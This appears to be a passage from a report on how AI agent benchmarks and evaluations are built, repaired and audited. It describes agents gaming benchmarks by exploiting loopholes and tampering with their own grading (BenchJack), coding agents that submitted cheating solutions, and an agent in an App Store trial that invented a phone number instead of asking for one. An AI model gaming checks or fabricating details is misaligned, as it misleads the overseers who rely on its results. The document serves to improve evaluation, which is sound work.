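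A quicker way to test a grader is to give it work whose quality is already known. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) recommends such control submissions, along with a pilot that compares a rubric's scores with human judgements. *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation* (Ghosh, 2026) presents a Hugging Face guide that includes an example. A Korean summary of the guide, *Hugging Face가 공개한 에이전트 평가를 위한 구축 가이드* (2026), describes eight tasks in which an agent fits curves to the peaks in a measurement of graphene, a form of carbon, and reports a ratio that indicates how many defects it has. A script written for the guide only read off the heights of the peaks, but it got the right ratio on all eight tasks, so a grader that checked only the ratio would have given it full marks. The evaluation now also checks the fitted curves. A short script like this can expose a lenient grader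 before anyone has paid for a run.

### Repairing benchmarks automatically

Wang and colleagues at Berkeley showed how to get near-perfect scores on popular benchmarks without solving any tasks, then tried to repair those benchmarks automatically. Their tool, BenchJack, directs a coding agent to look for loopholes, write a program that exploits them, and run it through the benchmark's normal evaluation. A second coding agent then changes the benchmark to block that program. BenchJack repeats this cycle on the changed version until it finds no new exploit or only a redesign could remove the remaining flaws.

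After one round of repairs, the original exploits almost never worked, but BenchJack often found new ones. The share of exploitable tasks fell by more than half on only four benchmarks: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-Bench Pro. The researchers continued with these four, and within three rounds the share was under 10 percent on each. It reached zero on WebArena and OSWorld. The paper's abstract gives the starting share as near 100 percent, but AgentBench started below 90.

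Repairs had already begun to work on these four benchmarks when the researchers chose them, so makers of other benchmarks can't count on the same success. Repairs failed on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench because the agent's work and the tests that grade it run in the same place, which lets the agent interfere with its own grading. A patch can block one way of interfering but leaves others open. To fix this, the makers have to design the benchmark so that it grades the work on a separate, clean machine.

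BenchJack also tested the repairs, so a result of zero means only that it found no further exploits. A stronger attacker might still find one. The repairs also deal only with cheating. SWE-Bench Pro could become almost impossible to cheat on and still have hundreds of tasks with unfair tests. A stricter grader might reject more honest work, so the makers should run known correct solutions through it after each repair.

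Automated repair needs little human labour, so it is practical for a benchmark that changes often. Wang and colleagues also wrote a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions for benchmark makers who prefer to look for loopholes themselves. It covers topics such as isolation, permissions and the handling of agents' output, and ends with attempts to cheat the benchmark before release.

### One harness for many agents

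Two teams can run the same benchmark in different ways, a problem that repairing tasks doesn't fix. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard addresses it with a shared harness. Kapoor and colleagues require a scaffold's developer to supply only one function, which takes a task and returns a response. The harness starts the machine, gives the agent the task, records every call to the model, counts the tokens, calculates the cost and applies the benchmark's grader. It can run hundreds of machines at once, which cuts an evaluation from weeks to hours.

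This standardizes the parts of the protocol that teams most often implement differently but lets each agent use its own scaffold, which can matter a great deal. The Korean summary of the Hugging Face guide cites an audit of Terminal-Bench 2.1 in which replacing OpenAI's Codex scaffold with Terminus-2 lowered an OpenAI model's accuracy by up to 29.9 points. The gap shrank when agents had more time, so the audit attributed it mainly to the time limit. A leaderboard that required one scaffold for every model could therefore give low scores to models that can solve the tasks but need more time in that scaffold.

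The first round cost about $40,000, or $1.84 per attempt. A benchmark run cost $13 on average for ScienceAgentBench and over $450 for Online Mind2Web. Kapoor and colleagues left Claude Opus 4.1 out of Online Mind2Web because they estimated testing it would cost $20,000. The budget also allowed only one run of most combinations. Five runs of each would have cost around $200,000.

A ranking by dollar cost can soon be out of date because prices change. OpenAI's o3, for example, became 80 percent cheaper after its release. The leaderboard therefore reports tokens as well. Claude Opus 4.1 was among the best choices for its token use on three of eight benchmarks, but among the best for its price on only one.

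A harness can't control every difference between runs. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace the model behind a name without notice, and that resellers may supply compressed versions that behave differently. A change to OpenAI's interface also broke several scaffolds. Someone who repeats a run six months later with the same harness and model name may therefore be testing a different model.

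The first round is good evidence that the harness works at scale. To find out how comparable it makes scores, two teams would have to run the same agents separately and check whether their results differed by more than chance. With a shared harness, though, one bug can distort every score on the leaderboard.

### Testing on fewer tasks

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) proposes cutting these costs by testing new agents only on tasks that between 30 and 70 percent of earlier agents solved. A task that all agents solve or all agents fail can't help rank them. If *p* is the share of agents that solve a task, the information the task gives about ability is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is one half.

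Ndzomga tried this on results from eight benchmarks, seven of which had enough tasks of middling difficulty. In one test, Ndzomga imitated the arrival of an unfamiliar agent by choosing the tasks using results from some scaffolds, then ranking agents that used another. The table shows how well the ranking on the chosen tasks matched the ranking on all tasks in that test, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

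| Benchmark | All tasks | Tasks kept | Match with full ranking | Typical saving per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 89 | 39 | 0.98 | no cost data |
| τ-bench airline | 50 | 28 | 0.96 | $10 |
| GAIA | 165 | 82 | 0.93 | $70 |
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 15 | 0.91 | $44 |
| Online Mind2Web | 300 | 95 | 0.91 | $189 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 21 | 0.90 | $95 |
| USACO | 307 | 93 | not tested | $39 |

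The reduced sets predict the order of agents much better than their scores. With the best way of choosing tasks for each benchmark, Ndzomga's predictions explained 90 percent of the variation in agents' full scores in the easiest test, but only 65 percent when the scaffold was new. Under the same conditions, about nine in ten pairs of agents kept their order. The pairs that changed places probably had similar scores, and those are often the pairs a buyer most needs to tell apart.

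Fewer tasks also mean wider error bars. A single run that scores 50 percent on the 21 tasks kept from the small SWE-bench set has a standard error of about 11 points, compared with 7 on all 50. Tasks of medium difficulty separate agents better, which partly offsets the larger error when the aim is to rank them.

The match in the table is also partly automatic, because the full ranking includes the selected tasks. On Terminal-Bench, random sets of the same size did just as well on average. Careful selection mattered more on CORE-Bench Hard, where tasks of medium difficulty averaged 0.90 across the tests, while random sets averaged 0.78 and the worst fell to 0.59.

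Ndzomga argues that giving up exact scores is a small loss, because faulty tasks and graders distort them anyway, and an error that affects all agents equally doesn't change their ranking. But faults often affect some agents more than others, as the repairs to Terminal-Bench 2.0 showed, and then the ranking is wrong too.

The method also needs results from five to ten agents on the full benchmark, and about fifteen before the choice of tasks becomes stable. A full run of the small SWE-bench set typically costs $163, so ten runs cost $1,630. A team that had to pay for those runs itself would need to test 18 more agents before it saved any money. A leaderboard that already has the results can start saving immediately, but it still has to run the full benchmark occasionally, because hard tasks become middling and middling tasks become easy as agents improve. The method didn't work on SciCode,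 because only about four of its 65 tasks were in the middle range.

Dropping the hardest tasks may remove many broken ones, because Aggarwal and Hu found most of the overly strict tests in SWE-bench Verified among the tasks that agents fail. But it also removes the tasks that could show that a new agent can do something no earlier agent could.

### An audit trail for every score

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail" for anyone who publishes scores. The trail would state how people reviewed the benchmark and what they removed, which unstated details the tests require, what the benchmark's makers did to limit leaks, and how much uncertainty remains. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, publishers would also report a separate score for that part.

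Ganhotra wants the same rule for companies' internal benchmarks. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1 percent on a benchmark called Expert-SWE (Internal), compared with 68.5 percent for GPT-5.4. It didn't report results for other companies' models or explain how it had chosen or checked the tasks. Outsiders can't tell whether the 4.6-point gain came from better programming ability or from tasks that happened to suit the new model.

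Even good audits can be published without the details other researchers need. OpenAI published its conclusions about SWE-bench Verified and SWE-Bench Pro but, as Ganhotra points out, not its verdict on each task. Other researchers therefore can't remove the tasks that OpenAI judged broken and recalculate the scores.

Nobody has tested whether an audit trail leads buyers to make better decisions. The evidence for disclosure comes from cases in which outsiders used published data. Readers found the copied fixes in IQuestLab's results because the company had released its logs, and Yu and colleagues could retest the top entries on SWE-bench Verified because their patches were available. Ndzomga's study was possible only because two leaderboards publish each agent's result on each task. Ndzomga asks all leaderboards to publish these results in one plain file, with a row for each agent and task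 giving the outcome, model, scaffold and date. Evaluators already have this information, so publishing it takes very little work. Logs take more work to release because someone may have to remove private information and test answers first.

Auditors disagree about which tasks are broken, so a company that reports a separate score for clean tasks could pick the audit that removes the most tasks its agent fails. To prevent this, the evaluator should decide which tasks to remove before seeing the agents' results, or leave the decision to someone with no stake in those results.

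### Official guidance and binding rules

Official advice on agent evaluation is mostly voluntary. Companies don't have to follow the draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The UK AI Security Institute publishes methods for studying logs and a free evaluation framework called Inspect, and some of its researchers helped write the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. The institute can't require companies to use any of these.

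The binding rules are more general. US law requires a company to have evidence for an advertised claim before making it. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them with standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art. That duty concerns serious risks to the public, so it may well not cover an agent's score in a sales brochure. Neither law sets a minimum number of runs or requires a company to publish its logs.

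### Testing agents in the open world

Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* (2026) that even better benchmarks would be limited in what they can measure. A benchmark needs tasks that can be specified precisely and graded automatically, and developers can train agents on exactly that kind of task, so scores may rise faster than the ability to do messier work. Benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are. An agent may fail because a website requires users to prove that they are human, or because an evaluator paying for hundreds of tasks can't spend much on each.

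One proposed remedy is to add a different kind of test, called an open-world evaluation. Researchers give an agent one or a few tasks in a real setting, each of which would take a person days or weeks. People may help when the agent meets an obstacle that has little to do with the ability being tested, and the researchers study the log in detail instead of calculating an average. The aim is to find out what agents can do under favourable conditions, before doing it becomes cheap and common.

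In their first trial, an agent had to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The researchers were less interested in the code than in the steps around it, such as signing the app, putting a privacy policy online, filling in Apple's forms and passing its review. The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 in the OpenClaw scaffold. Setup took about eight hours of staff time and $50 of model use, and two dry runs exposed faults in it. The researchers told the agent that this was an evaluation and that unnecessary requests for help would count against it.

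The agent built and submitted an app for breathing exercises in 45 minutes, for about $25. Apple took ten days to approve it. Meanwhile, the agent kept checking for news, at first every five minutes, and these checks accounted for most of the total cost of about $1,000. Partway through, without any instruction, it found a cheaper way to check, which cut the cost from $35 an hour to $3.

Kapoor and colleagues count two errors by the agent. It couldn't find login details it had received earlier, so a person had to help. It also invented a phone number for Apple's reviewers instead of asking for a real one, and nobody noticed until later. People stepped in four other times because of Apple's rules or faults in the set-up. The count of two excludes product flaws such as a sound switch that does nothing and a badly formatted screenshot on the app's store page.

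### What one case can show

The trial shows that an agent can get an app into the App Store with very little help. One success doesn't establish how often an agent would succeed, because even an agent that succeeds only one time in five could do so on its first attempt. Apple's reviewers raised no objections, so the trial also gives no evidence of how the agent would respond to a rejection.

For some purposes, it is enough to know that an agent can publish an app. A spammer can keep trying, and even with a 10 percent success rate would spend only about $250 on building and submitting apps for each one published. The researchers warned Apple four weeks before they published their results. A company that wants an agent to publish its apps without supervision needs much more evidence, because it has to know how often things go wrong and how badly.

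A single failure is weaker evidence about what an agent can do than a single success, because the agent may have been unlucky or might have succeeded with a different scaffold. Kapoor and colleagues also warn against using single trials to compare agents, because one agent's results could vary more between attempts than the results of two different agents.

Human help makes an agent's results harder to interpret. Papailiopoulos and collaborators asked two coding agents to train a model to work like a general-purpose computer. Both agents failed when working alone and submitted solutions that cheated, but one succeeded with human guidance. Someone could cite these results as evidence for or against the agents' ability, so evaluators need to record when, why and how people stepped in.

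Evaluators also need to state in advance what they are measuring. Nicholas Carlini of Anthropic had Claude build a compiler (a program that turns source code into software a computer can run) for about $20,000. It could compile the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, but users complained of basic faults, and people argued about whether the project had succeeded. The project was strong evidence that agents can work productively for a long time on a well-defined job, but much weaker evidence that they can produce software ready for the public.

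Princeton University reports that CRUX, the project behind the app trial, has since completed several more experiments. They include the two research papers that expert reviewers rejected, so the method can reveal failures as well as successes. A record of many such trials would be more informative than any one of them, provided that the researchers publish the failures too.

### Where the remedies conflict

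Keeping tasks secret protects them from contamination but prevents outsiders from checking them. Releasing a random sample partly solves this. Suppose a benchmark's makers publish 24 of 100 tasks, chosen at random, and auditors find faults in three. The share of faulty tasks among other tasks of the same kind could be anywhere from about 4 to 31 percent. This is a useful warning, but the range is too wide to replace an audit of all 100. The makers could also let an independent auditor see the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement, or publish them once the benchmark is no longer in use.

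A frozen environment makes results easier to repeat, and the Agentic Benchmark Checklist recommends one. Changes to live websites broke some of OSWorld's tasks, for example. But a company wants an agent that can cope when websites change, and in a frozen copy, an agent that has learned one page layout looks as good as one that can handle any layout. Steunebrink treats this as a trade-off that a benchmark's designers have to settle. Designers could use frozen copies to compare agents, and a smaller set of live or deliberately altered sites to test how well the results carry over.

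Repairs create a similar problem, because old and new scores no longer measure the same thing. If the makers correct 28 tasks, someone has to pay to test the old agents again. Leaving the faults in place keeps the scores comparable, but they remain wrong. Numbering the versions and testing a few agents on both would let readers see how much of a change in scores came from the repair.

Strict standards also favour rich laboratories. Requiring five runs, a full audit and a human review of the logs for every score would cost a large company little compared with training a model, but it could shut out a university group or a small firm. Independent testers often have similarly small budgets, so the rule could leave large companies as the main source of acceptable evidence about their own products.

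Sharing reduces these costs. *Evaluating agents entirely on the Hub* (Rogge, 2026), published by Hugging Face, describes testing six open models on a difficult engineering benchmark using only machines rented from the company. Renting removes the need for special equipment, though the team still has to pay for computing. Standards of evidence could also depend on the claim. A group that reports one run with an honest error bar should be able to publish it, while a company that claims to lead by 2 points should have to provide enough evidence to support such a small gap.

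### A protocol for a small team

A team that wants to choose between two agents for its own work could do the following:

1. **Write down the decision first.** State what the agent would be used for, how much better one agent must be to justify its price, and which errors would rule it out.
2. **Collect about 60 tasks from the team's own recent work.** Leave out anything whose answer is public, and state what the agent may look up.
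3. **Test the grader.** Give it a correct answer, a correct but unusual answer, an empty answer and the cheapest shortcut anyone can think of.
4. **Keep the agent away from the answers.** Grade its work on a separate machine, and start each task with a clean copy of the environment.
5. **Try five extra tasks and read every log.** Fix what is broken, then fix the scaffold settings, time limits, number of runs and treatment of crashes for the real test.
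6. **Run both agents on every task before repeating any.** Then repeat the whole set if there is money left, and record the cost of each attempt.
7. **Read a random sample of successes and failures.** Look for shortcuts among the successes, and for missing files, crashes and unfair grading among the failures.
8. **Compare the agents task by task.** Report the error bar, the cost and every failed or excluded attempt, and ask someone with no stake in the choice to check the tasks and a few logs.

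Running both agents twice on each of 60 tasks takes 240 attempts. At the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's average of $1.84 per attempt, they would cost about $440, although long tasks or expensive models could cost far more. If the tasks vary in difficulty like those in the earlier 500-task example, a lead of less than about 9 points could easily be luck. If the lead is that small, the team could treat the agents as equal and choose the cheaper one, or the one whose mistakes would do less harm.
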